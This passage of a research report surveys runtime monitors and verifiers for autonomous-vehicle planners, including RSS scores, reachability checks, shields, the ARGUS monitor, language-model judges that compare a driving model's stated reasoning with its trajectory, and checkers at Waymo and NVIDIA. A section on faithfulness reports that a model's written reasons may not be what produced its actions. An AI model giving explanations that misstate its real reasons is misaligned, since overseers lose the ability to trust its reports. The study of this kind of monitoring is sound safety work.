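- for "always during this period", take the smallest score in the period
- for "at some moment during this period", take the largest

Say a car cuts in after one second, and the monitor records how far the gap exceeds the RSS distance:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap minus safe distance (metres) | +4 | −8 | −5 | −2 | +1 |

At second 4, the rule "the gap has always been safe since second 0" has a score of −8, so the car has broken it. A more reasonable rule is "the gap has been safe at some moment in the last three seconds". Its score at second 4 is the largest of −8, −5, −2 and +1, which is +1, so there is no alarm. If the car had dropped back more slowly and the last value were −1, the score would be −1 and there would be an alarm. The reason given would be that the car has had three seconds to restore the gap and is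 still a metre short.

Both rules refer only to the past, so the monitor doesn't need to predict anything. To reject a plan before the car acts on it, the monitor must also predict where other road users might be when the car gets there.

### Where could the other cars be?

Engineers can answer this by applying reachability analysis to the surrounding traffic. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s² will be between 16 and 21 metres further along the road after one second. After three seconds, it may have braked to a stop at 25 metres or travelled as far as 69. If it can also accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², it may be up to 9 metres to either side, which is more than two lanes.

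A verifier that rejected every plan touching these positions would soon leave the car with no acceptable plan. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, note that worst-case assumptions suit short planning periods but are impractical for longer ones. They recommend including only movements that are physically possible and obey traffic rules.

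Stahl and Diermeyer's module, the Supervisor, does this for an autonomous race car. According to its documentation, Trajectory Supervisor's *SupMod Rule Reach Sets*, the check takes the planned trajectory, a map and a list of objects, and has four steps:

1. Calculate the area the car would occupy at regular intervals along the planned trajectory.
2. Calculate the reachable positions of every other vehicle over the same period.
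3. Work out which rules currently apply, and mark the positions that a vehicle could reach only by breaking them.
4. Remove the marked positions and look for possible collisions in the rest.

If there is an overlap, the monitor can report when and where it occurs and which vehicle is involved, for example "the car ahead could be at this point after 2.4 seconds". Other modules in the Trajectory Supervisor software each check a different aspect of safety, and the software combines their results into an overall rating of 0 for unsafe or 1 for safe. An engineer can look up which module caused a rating of 0.

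Stahl and Diermeyer report that the Supervisor ran in real time and worked in scenarios with deliberately inserted faults and on data from real runs. An earlier paper on the same project, *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), acknowledges its limits in scenes with moving vehicles. In its tests, the reference labels included long stretches in which either verdict counted as acceptable, so the monitor could hardly fail there. The paper also says that a thorough validation should run the monitor on the vehicle, without letting it intervene, instead of on recorded data. A racetrack is also an unusual setting, with extreme speeds but no pedestrians or junctions.

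Other researchers have tested similar checks on road traffic. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* aims for "legal safety", meaning the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. In critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic, the car carried out only safe trajectories, even when its planner was unaware of other road users. The test is demanding because such a planner will propose many dangerous paths. Developers also need to know how often the monitor intervened and how much progress the car made, since a car that stayed parked would pass the same test. Pek and Althoff ran their version on a BMW 7-series test car and found it fast enough to check planned trajectories as the car drove.

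The weak point is the removal of illegal movements. If the verifier excludes the possibility of a car running a red light, it will accept a path across a junction in front of a driver who is about to run one. It could restore the removed positions once it detects a car breaking the rule, but by then there may be little time to respond.

A path can also end without a collision but leave the car in a state from which no fallback can prevent one. Wang and Althoff therefore require the car to remain in states from which it can avoid collisions indefinitely. They also explain that an earlier system's safety guarantee for RSS at intersections does not hold because it assumed that braking is always safe. A car that stops in the middle of a junction may be hit from the side.

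### Rules about objects and their relations

Some traffic rules depend more on how things are related than on distances. A scene graph represents each road user, lane and sign as a node, and each relation as a labelled link between two nodes, such as "van, in, left lane" or "van, beside, our car". A rule could reject a lane change if any vehicle is beside our car and in the lane the planned path enters. The monitor searches the graph for this pattern and raises an alarm if it finds a match, with the matching links as the reason.

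Because the rule covers any vehicle, an engineer doesn't need to specify in advance which one matters. The Bosch and Cariad planner missed a car two lanes away because it checked only one lane to the side. A rule about every vehicle heading for the same space would have covered that car, as long as the graph had a link for "heading for". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* describes Spatio-temporal Perception Logic, which also allows rules about all the objects in view, including their positions in two or three dimensions.

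The links lose information, though. If "beside" means within 10 metres, a van at 10.5 metres has no such link, and the graph looks the same as if the van were far away. A robustness score would show that the plan was close to the limit.

Rules can also help resolve conflicts between a car's subsystems. Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal built a monitoring system called Anomaly Detection through Explanations. Each subsystem has a "reasonableness monitor" that checks its output against rules and common-sense facts. For example, if the vision system labels an object as a traffic cone but the object crosses the road at walking pace, the label conflicts with the fact that cones don't move by themselves. Each monitor sends its verdict and reasons in a shared symbolic language to a synthesizer, which compares the verdicts and resolves conflicts using a fixed order of priorities.

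Slides by Gilpin (2021) apply this to a simulation of the fatal Uber crash. The top-level goal is "passenger is safe", which requires safe transitions and no threatening objects. The vision system's labels for the object are inconsistent, so its monitor recommends discounting them. The sensor data monitor finds a large, moving object and recommends avoiding it. The synthesizer can therefore act on the recommendation to avoid the object without knowing what it is.

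According to Gilpin's doctoral thesis (2020), the synthesizer produces a tree of arguments that a person can search to find what supported a decision or what would have changed it. This explains more than a single shortfall in metres does. But the priorities could also produce a wrong answer with a readable explanation. If lidar picks up a cloud of exhaust fumes and the camera correctly shows an empty road, a system that prioritizes avoiding large objects may swerve to avoid an object that isn't there.

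Someone also has to write the rules and common-sense facts. Gilpin built the architecture by hand, with a monitor for each subsystem, and the first results, on simulated scenarios, were preliminary. Later tests by Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal used driving data as well as scenarios, but a car in ordinary traffic would need far more common-sense facts than those tests did.

### From a proof to running software

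A rule is more trustworthy if engineers have proved that obeying it keeps the car safe. But the proof covers a model, not the software in the car. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) connects the two by checking whether the running software satisfies the conditions of the proof.

Autoware is an open-source driving system that researchers and companies use on real vehicles. Ishii studied its controller, which turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. The 2024 review found no monitoring papers on control, so this study belongs in one of the rows that the review's table left empty.

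Ishii first used KeYmaera X, as Prebet and colleagues did, to prove two properties of a simplified car that steers towards a waypoint, a point on the planned path. The first is that if the car's commands meet certain conditions, the car stays close to an arc leading to the waypoint and has an acceptable speed when it reaches the waypoint. The second is that some sequence of commands will take it there.

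The main steering condition is

| k × (x² + y² − ε²) / 2 − y | < ε

Here x is how far ahead the waypoint is, y is how far it is to the left, k is the curvature of the car's path, and ε is the allowed error. Roughly, the formula tests whether the car would pass within ε of the waypoint if it kept turning at the same rate. For example, if the waypoint is 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, and the car turns left along a circle with a radius of 100 metres, then k is 0.01 and the left side of the formula is about 0.5. The car would miss the waypoint by about half a metre, so the condition fails if the allowed error is 0.2 metres.

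Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using two simulators, and divided the recordings into stretches that each led to one waypoint. With allowed errors of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the results were as follows:

| | Simple simulator | Physics-based simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met, so no verdict | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Conditions met, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
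| Conditions met, waypoint missed | 0% | 0% |
| Conditions broken, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions broken, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

If a broken condition counts as an alarm, the monitor's recall was 100% among the stretches with a verdict. Its precision was 84% in the simple simulator and 90% in the other. No stretch that met the conditions missed its waypoint at any of the error limits Ishii tried. The proof did not guarantee this result, because it showed only that suitable commands exist, not that Autoware would choose them.

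About a tenth of the stretches did not meet the starting conditions, so the proof gives no assurance about them. Seven drives in one simulator and 19 in the other failed before producing any recordings. Ishii ran the checks after the drives, but the checks need so little computing that a car could run them on the road.

The monitor also checks only whether the car follows its path, so a car that follows its path into a cyclist would pass. The controller is conventional software rather than a neural network. The same conditions could be applied to a neural controller, since they use only the car's position, speed and commands, but Ishii did not test one.

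### Shields that are too large to read

Engineers can also have a computer work out the rules in the form of a shield, which lists the actions a learned driver may take in each situation. A program uses a model of the world to calculate, for every action in every situation, the probability of breaking a safety requirement, assuming the car takes the safest action at every later step. The shield blocks the action if this probability is above a chosen limit.

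The result is usually a very large table. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports what happens when a decision tree replaces the table for a simulated motorway, where the shield has to keep the car at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The paper compares a single tree with a hierarchy of smaller ones. Tree sizes are numbers of nodes, and the last column is an average:

| Motorway | Entries in the table | Single tree | First-level tree | Second-level trees |
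|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The first-level tree sorts situations into four groups: safe, where any action is allowed; critical, where only some are; dangerous, where every action carries too much risk; and unsafe, where the car has already broken the requirement. A second-level tree then explains which actions are allowed in that group. In the paper's example, an obstacle is 4 metres ahead. The first tree classes this as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second allows only braking because the distance is under 5 metres. If the user asks why the car may not hold its speed, the system shows that the car would be 2 metres from the obstacle at the next step, and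 that even braking would then lead to a collision within two more steps.

The hierarchy helps most where speed can vary. At a fixed speed, the single trees have only 7 and 18 nodes, so there is little to simplify. Even the 555-node tree may be small enough for some purposes. If it is well balanced, each verdict depends on about eight or nine tests, which an engineer can follow after an incident. Reviewing the entire tree before release is much harder, and the smaller trees are most useful for that.

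The first-level tree reproduces the shield's four groups without error, unlike a surrogate that agrees with its black box 98% of the time. Rudin's point about perfect explanations favours the tree here, since a car could use an exact tree as the verifier and discard the table. The paper measures readability only by the number of nodes and leaves a user study for later.

A readable shield can still enforce a poor requirement. The simulated car travels at 20 to 29 m/s, and the 20 metres that the shield enforces is only half the RSS distance calculated above for 20 m/s. Engineers can see from the trees how the shield keeps that distance, but they have to justify the choice of 20 metres themselves.

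### Readable rules with opaque inputs

The strongest objection to written rules is that a neural network usually supplies their inputs. According to *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024), Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect an articulated lorry in a 2016 accident. A readable rule can't help if the lorry is missing from the list of objects.

Smaller errors are easier to allow for. Suppose perception measures a gap of 42 metres, which passes the 40.4-metre rule, but the true gap is 39 metres. If engineers know that the measurement can be up to 3 metres too high, the monitor can subtract 3 metres before applying the rule, and it will reject the plan. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) uses formal methods to include uncertain measurements in the check more generally. The result is only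 as reliable as the assumed limit on the error, and neural networks don't come with such a limit.

Hoxha and colleagues use conformal prediction to estimate an error margin from data. They run the network on scenes where the true values are known and record how much it overestimates each score. They then choose a margin that covers the error in about 90% of those scenes and subtract it from every new score. The monitor certifies a moment as safe only if the result is at least zero. The 90% guarantee requires the new scenes to resemble the ones used to set the margin.

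The monitor also works when the rules change. A developer may want different rules for motorways and school zones, and training a new network for each set would be slow. The error in the minimum or maximum of several scores is never larger than the largest error among those scores. Engineers can therefore combine the network's outputs into new rules and recalculate the margin from stored errors, without retraining.

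Hoxha and colleagues compared two designs. One predicts seven current quantities, such as the clearance in front, and stores them as a history. The other directly predicts 70 scores, with an "always" score and an "at some moment" score for each quantity over each of five periods. They prove that these 70 scores are the smallest set of predictions that supports every combination of the 70 basic rules, because someone might want to check any basic rule on its own, so its score has to be recoverable.

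The first design becomes very cautious over long periods because its margin must cover the worst error at any moment in the stored history. In a simulated crossroads test of a rule spanning 16 time steps, it certified 60% of moments, compared with 87.4% for the second design. The rule held at practically every moment, so nearly every warning was needless.

The results on real traffic from Waymo's motion dataset were worse for some rules. One safety rule held 62% of the time. If the car treats every uncertified moment as an alarm, the published figures imply the following:

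| | Stored quantities | Direct scores |
|---|---|---|
| Moments certified as safe | 16.3% | 32.6% |
| Recall | 98.6% | 92.6% |
| Precision | 45% | 52% |

A monitor that always raised an alarm would have 38% precision, so neither design is much more selective than that. These figures also use the weaker form of the guarantee, which applies to one randomly chosen moment in each recording. When the guarantee must cover every moment of an 8.8-second recording, the designs certify only 3.0% and 4.3%.

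Hoxha and colleagues highlight a better result for a lane-change rule, where the two designs certified 68% and 77% of moments and made no false certifications. But the rule held at almost every moment in the test, so there was almost no opportunity for a false certification. The network also received small overhead drawings of the traffic instead of camera images. Glare, rain and hidden pedestrians would probably make both its errors and the margins larger.

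*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* defines rules without named quantities such as distance. A pretrained network converts each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and a rule can then require the embeddings of the car's camera images to stay close to, or far from, those of the reference images.

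In one example, a robot arm's gripper must not be holding an object. The reference images show an empty gripper, and the limit on the distance from them is 0.409. Over four images, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.427. The score is the limit minus the largest distance, or about −0.02, and a negative score means the robot has broken the rule. The logic is as clear as in the example with the gap between two cars, but nobody can say what 0.02 means physically. The paper acknowledges that people can't yet fully interpret these conditions.

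The monitor did fairly well in a simple navigation task with a simulated car. It agreed with rules based on the true position more than 96% of the time, and its F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.85. On real recordings of robot arms, it averaged an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model, though this test had only five episodes. None of the tests involved road traffic. The monitor fits the 2024 definition only partly, because its conditions have no readable meaning.

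### Rules that are too cautious or incomplete

In the Waymo recordings, vehicles broke that safety rule 38% of the time and another rule 60% of the time, even before accounting for the network's errors. A car that braked at each violation would endanger the traffic behind it. Some of the caution therefore comes from the rules themselves, and better perception would not remove it.

In RSS, much of the caution comes from the assumed braking rates. If the front car could brake at no more than 4 m/s², like the rear car, the required gap would fall from 40.4 metres to 15.4. If the rear car's response time were one second instead of half a second, the gap would rise to 56.5 metres. Engineers can debate these values openly and change them, which they can't do with a network's parameters. But no single set of values suits every road, and in dense traffic other drivers may cut into a 40-metre gap,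 which breaks the rule again.

Missing rules are harder to deal with because they never trigger an alarm. The RSS formula above covers only the car in front, so another rule has to cover the traffic behind. Stahl and Diermeyer started from a list of safety requirements for a trajectory and developed checks for them. Other engineers can read such a list and notice if it omits the traffic behind, though they can't prove that the list is complete. A gap in a network's training is much harder to spot.

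## How can an end-to-end driving model be monitored?

Most of the checks described so far start from a list of objects, but an end-to-end model that turns camera images straight into a trajectory may never produce one. A verifier can still check the trajectory, or any objects and maps that developers have also trained the model to output. Some recent models also write a sentence about what they are going to do, which a verifier can compare with the trajectory.

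A verifier can make only a few checks from the trajectory alone. For example, if the trajectory follows a curve with a radius of 50 metres at 20 m/s, the sideways acceleration is 20²/50 = 8 m/s². That is close to the limit of a road car's tyres, so the verifier can reject the plan without other information. To check whether a cyclist is in the way, it also needs data about the car's surroundings.

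If developers train the network to output a list of detected objects along with the trajectory, as Waymo does, a verifier can use the list to check the trajectory against the RSS distance or any other written rule. But the list and the trajectory may depend on the same internal layers, so if the planner misses a cyclist, the verifier could too. To avoid this, engineers can give the verifier its own perception system.

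### Checking the trajectory with separate perception

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, built a monitor of this kind for end-to-end planners. It works as follows:

1. A separate neural network, BEVFormer, turns the camera images into a view from above, with the position, size, speed and direction of each road user.
2. A simple formula for vehicle motion predicts where the car and the vehicles around it will be over the next 3 seconds. Pedestrians keep their current speed and direction.
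3. The monitor enlarges the predicted outlines to allow for errors, up to double the size for other vehicles, and looks for overlaps.
4. It records a hazard if it finds an overlap and the predicted collision is no later than at the previous check.
5. If four of the last five checks record a hazard, a fallback takes over. The planner regains control after 20 clear checks in a row.

The fallback also takes over if the car is about to run a stop signal, or if it has stayed stopped where there is no stop signal. It plans a path around obstacles and sets the car's speed with a formula based on the gap to whatever is ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The first step is a black box, but an engineer can follow everything after it, including which two outlines overlapped and when.

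Wang and colleagues tested the monitor with three planners on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. They also ran it with exact positions from the simulator in place of BEVFormer's estimates:

| | TCP | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes finished without a violation, planner alone | 14.6% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| With monitor | 32.7% | 39.6% | 39.1% |
| With monitor and exact positions | 38.6% | 52.3% | 44.6% |
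| Collisions per km, planner alone | 8.2 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| With monitor | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| With monitor and exact positions | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

On average, the monitor's precision was 64% and its recall 94%. A takeover counted as correct if it came within 3 seconds before a violation. (Presumably the violations come from runs without the monitor, since a successful takeover leaves no violation to count.)

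Only about half of the collisions disappeared, despite the 94% recall. Using exact positions helped only a little more, so perception errors cannot be the main reason for the remaining collisions. The fallback may often have taken over too late, or crashed while it was driving. On 20 longer routes, no planner finished any of them without a violation, with or without the monitor.

Two details suggest that a real car would do worse. Each check takes about 365 milliseconds because of BEVFormer, so four consecutive checks would take 1.5 seconds, half the period the monitor looks ahead. At 50 km/h, the car travels 20 metres in those 1.5 seconds. A simulator can pause while the monitor computes, so the results may not include this delay. The fallback's speed formula also treats 20 m/s² as comfortable braking, more than twice what most road cars can achieve.

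Acting on a single alarm would be faster but cause more needless takeovers. In a small test on ten routes, precision was 30% when one alarm was enough and 67% when the monitor required four out of five. Recall was 100% in both cases, but fell to 67% when the monitor required five out of five.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks the planner's proposals before the car acts on them. If no proposal passes, the system looks for a recovery manoeuvre, which must also pass a check. If that search fails, the car brakes conservatively, which does not have to pass the check. This last resort has the weakest assurance because the car uses it only when nothing better is available, whereas in the Simplex architecture the fallback is the part that engineers trust most.

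### Comparing the trajectory with the model's own words

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes its reasoning and then produces an action. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, an open model with 10 billion parameters, might write that it will change to the left lane because the traffic ahead is slow and there is a clear gap. It then outputs a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. The written reasoning refers to lanes and vehicles, which the trajectory alone does not, so a monitor can check whether the two agree.

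*Drive the Thoughts*, from a team at the University of Virginia, tests this idea. The team ran Alpamayo in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives and collected 150 descriptions, each paired with a trajectory. They chose the scenes for variety, so the rates below do not describe ordinary driving.

People first judged whether each description was reliable, meaning that its claims about the scene were true, the manoeuvre was safe, and the reasons given supported the manoeuvre. 100 of the 150 descriptions passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made a claim the images did not support, such as saying a vehicle was "ahead" when it was in the next lane. Descriptions of following another car were reliable more often (40 of 52) than descriptions of lane changes (16 of 42).

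The team then compared three monitors on the 100 reliable pairs. In 26 of those pairs, people had judged that the trajectory did not match the description.

The rule-based monitor translates both the description and the trajectory into actions from a fixed list. It looks up the description's wording in a dictionary of 200 phrases and classifies the trajectory by thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature. If an action in the description is missing from the trajectory or comes in the wrong order, the monitor raises an alarm.

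The second monitor gives a judge, usually a large language model, the description and the car's planned position, speed and acceleration every 0.8 seconds. The judge scores the match from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear agreement), and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. This method can handle unusual wording, but the positions are given relative to the car's initial heading, so a bend in the road can look like a manoeuvre.

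The third monitor, called lane-aware, corrects for the bend. It searches a detailed map for the lane that best fits the trajectory and adds the car's distance from the lane centre to the judge's input. In one case, Alpamayo wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, and its trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading. The second monitor raised a false alarm. But the lane curved right, and the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane centre to 0.54 metres left of it, so the lane-aware monitor accepted the plan.

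These are the results for detecting mismatches, with the median time for one check:

| Monitor | Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | 41% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Positions only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 55% | 69% | 0.61 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% | 81% | 0.82 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 81% | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
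| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 59% | 88% | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 51% | 88% | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

Lane information mattered more than the size of the judge. Qwen, a small model, did better with that information than Opus did without it.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. Alpamayo produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds, so it makes about 37 more in the time DeepSeek takes to judge one. Jev is fast enough because it returns a probability for each score without writing any text, but almost half of its alarms are false. Successive plans overlap, so a monitor may not need to check every one.

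A stricter alarm rule can reduce false alarms, but it misses more mismatches. For the lane-aware monitor with Qwen, requiring two alarms in a row raised precision from 58% to 88% and lowered recall from 88% to 60%. The team suggests matching the threshold to the response. An alarm only at a score of 1 is precise enough to justify a fallback manoeuvre but misses most mismatches. An alarm at any score up to 4 catches nearly all of them, but it raises so many false alarms that it suits only a minor response, such as saving the plan for later review.

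### Consistent, safe and faithful

A plan that matches its description can still be dangerous, and the description may not give the real reason for it. The three properties come apart in simple cases:

- **Consistency** means that the car does what the model wrote. If the model writes "change lanes to the left" and the trajectory stays in the lane, the plan is inconsistent, even if staying there is perfectly safe.
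- **Safety** means that the trajectory does not create a hazard. If the model writes "nudge left to overtake" and the trajectory does so with a car coming the other way, the plan is consistent and dangerous.
- **Faithfulness** means that the stated reason actually produced the action. If the model writes that it is slowing for a red light but would have slowed anyway for the car in front, the plan can be consistent and safe while the explanation is false.

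The monitors in *Drive the Thoughts* test only whether a trajectory is consistent with its description, so the value of their alarms depends on how often mismatched trajectories are also unsafe. People judged 9 of the trajectories in the 100 reliable pairs unsafe. Seven were among the 26 mismatches, and the other two matched their descriptions. A perfect consistency monitor would therefore have missed two of the nine unsafe trajectories, and 19 of its 26 alarms would have been for trajectories judged safe.

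The lane-aware monitor flagged the seven unsafe mismatches with every judge. With Opus as the judge, it also raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe plans. The team compared it with two baselines, which it calls simple reference points. One looks for unusual camera images and flagged three of the nine unsafe plans, with 16 false alarms. The other raises an alarm when another road user is within the area the car could reach in 2 seconds. It flagged four of the nine, with 33 false alarms. The team could not include ARGUS because the simulator does not supply some of the information ARGUS needs, such as the state of traffic lights.

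Nine unsafe plans are too few to estimate recall precisely. Seven out of nine gives a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 97%. A separate set contained 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, 10 of which were mismatches. The lane-aware monitor flagged 7 to 10 of the 15, depending on the judge.

Selecting reliable descriptions by hand hides a further weakness. The full set of 150 pairs included 17 unsafe trajectories, and people had excluded the descriptions for eight of them. No one screens descriptions while a car is driving. If the model wrongly describes a lane as clear and drives into it, the trajectory matches the description, so a consistency monitor would not flag it.

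Faithfulness needs a different test, in which researchers change a model's reasoning and see whether its action changes. *Drive the Thoughts* reports that the VLADriveBench study did this and found that reasoning influences actions in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in another model, ORION. Foutter and colleagues found that further training with reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo models' trajectories while their written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. These findings are compatible because written reasoning can affect a model's action without being a complete or accurate explanation of it.

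A monitor used only to stop bad plans does not need faithful explanations, because a mismatch between the explanation and the trajectory signals a problem whatever its cause. An engineer who wants to know why the car braked does need a faithful explanation, and a high consistency score does not show that an explanation is faithful.

### Can a person follow the checker?

Of the monitors in *Drive the Thoughts*, only the rule-based one is interpretable by design. An engineer can look up the phrase and threshold behind each of its verdicts, but the monitor misses about two in three mismatches. The lane-aware monitor has readable inputs, such as "0.54 metres left of the lane centre", but a black box turns them into a score. Most of the judges can add a short justification, which raises the problem of faithfulness again. Jev provides no justification.

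Some of the judges' errors are easy to understand from their inputs. Qwen rejected one plan, which was to stop, because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second. It rejected another, which was to keep a distance from the car in front, because the trajectory sped up from 9.3 to 10.2 m/s. The input contained no information about the other car, so the judge could not determine whether the gap was shrinking.

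The rule-based monitor's low score is weak evidence against readable rules, because that monitor never received the distance from the lane centre. A fairer test would give it the same information the judges received. A language model could translate the description into one of a fixed list of manoeuvres, and a written rule could then check whether the trajectory matches. For "nudge left", the rule might require the car to move at least half a metre to the left relative to the lane without leaving it. The trajectory around the rubbish bin would pass, since the car moved 1.5 metres. An engineer could check the translation and the measurement separately.

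*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda with a similar division of labour. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and vision-language systems, would help write monitors, and separate tools would check them. A model would propose a monitoring rule based on a requirement, a formal tool would test the rule against that requirement, and any counterexample would go back to the model so it could try again. The finished monitor would run in a Simplex architecture.

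Suppose a car must give way to pedestrians at a crossing, and the model proposes the rule "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car stops before it". This rule omits people waiting at the kerb. If engineers have written a formal requirement that includes them, a solver can find the missing case. If the requirement omits them too, the rule passes the check, and the monitor won't detect when the car fails to give way to them.

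Zheng and colleagues also note that a monitor cannot check every property while the car is driving. Some properties depend on quantities that the car cannot observe or on what happens later, and others take too long to evaluate. Their monitors use an explicit model of the scene, with objects and the relations between them, so developers would have to add such a model to a pure end-to-end system. The paper is an agenda based on a research seminar and does not test the complete design.

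### Checkers in production cars

Waymo and NVIDIA both describe independent checkers that run beside learned planners. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its checker, the separate onboard layer mentioned earlier, compares each proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws. Its techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". A person may be able to read the limits themselves, but probably could not follow how a learned system applies them.

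It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo's 2025 description lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same foundation model that generates trajectories. If the layer relies on those signals, an error in the model could affect both the plan and the check. Neither document reports how many trajectories the layer rejects, how many of those rejections are justified, or how many dangerous plans it misses.

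Waymo has a commercial reason to emphasise such layers. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues that competitors who rely on a single end-to-end system are taking a risk because even the best AI models still hallucinate.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's design, which Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes as an end-to-end driving system paired with a parallel "classical safety stack". A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief for its Halos safety system shows the end-to-end model and a modular stack both leading to safety guardrails, which output either the validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. SelfDrivingCars360 describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking. If that is accurate, they are closer to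 the 2024 definition than Waymo's layer is, because engineers can trace a guardrail's decision to a rule.

The CLA may not run the model that *Drive the Thoughts* tested. NVIDIA calls it the first passenger car to feature Alpamayo, but The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reports that NVIDIA intends Alpamayo as a "teacher" in the cloud, with smaller versions eventually running in cars. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" for Alpamayo itself but doesn't explain them.

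| | Waymo | NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | A separate layer checks every proposed trajectory | A classical safety stack runs beside the end-to-end system |
| Measured | Crash rates for the whole system: by Waymo's count, less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers | Euro NCAP's safety rating for the whole car: the best overall score of 2025 |
| Only claimed | The layer is a "hard backstop" against unsafe paths | The safety stack helps keep the car "within safe boundaries" |

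The measurements cover the whole vehicle, so they don't show how well the checkers work. A low crash rate could come from a planner that rarely makes mistakes, and Euro NCAP's score includes how well the car protects people in a crash. These two companies are only examples, and other developers may use similar checkers.

*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) explains why measuring a whole driving system is hard. Developers have to show that the system fails only about once in every 10 million to 100 million hours of driving. To be 95% confident that it fails no more than once per 10 million hours, they would need about 30 million hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 cars more than three years of driving day and night.

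A monitor's failure rate is easier to measure. Suppose a planner proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail to handle one in 1,000 of those plans. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the car fails once in 10 million hours. Developers could support the one-in-1,000 figure by testing the monitor and fallback on about 3,000 dangerous plans in a simulator, provided that the pair handled every plan and the plans resembled those the planner makes on the road.

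## Do a monitor's reasons help drivers, engineers and safety assessors?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a monitor's reasons help the people who receive them. The 2024 review found no user study among its 13 monitoring papers, and Kuznietsov and colleagues note that these methods are not designed to match people's trust to how well a system works. The closest evidence since then comes from explanations of a planner, and suggests that short, named reasons can help people predict what a car will do.

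### A planner that shows its concepts

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, to make a learned planner easier to understand. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, describe it in a preprint, and the journal *Nature* published a later version in September 2026. CW-Net sits in the middle of the planner:

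1. The planner's existing layers turn data from cameras and lidar into an internal summary of the scene.
2. A classifier turns the summary into scores for named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle".
3. The planner's final stage uses these scores to choose a trajectory.
4. A display shows the scores to the people in the car.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained the classifier on 130 million labelled scenes. It also trained the wrapped planner to imitate the original planner's decisions. This training resembles a surrogate's, but the wrapped planner then drives the car, so its concept scores come from the model in control.

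Driving performance fell only slightly. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports a difference of less than 1% on a benchmark. Tomov works for Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors. This average could still hide a few rare scenes in which the wrapped planner drives much worse.

### What the safety driver had got wrong

The team put CW-Net on a Motional test car with an experienced safety driver and described three situations in which the display corrected a mistaken belief about the planner. In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display read "approaching stopped vehicle", which showed that the planner was reacting to a vehicle that did not exist.

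In another situation, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken him into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up this experimental planner to use information about cyclists. The planned trajectory would have hit him, and a backup braking system had stopped the car each time.

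A planned stop and a last-moment intervention can look much the same to a driver. After ten safe stops, the driver may conclude that the planner is good with cyclists, when it failed all ten times. The display rightly lowered the driver's trust, but a study that counted higher trust as success would have scored the display as a failure.

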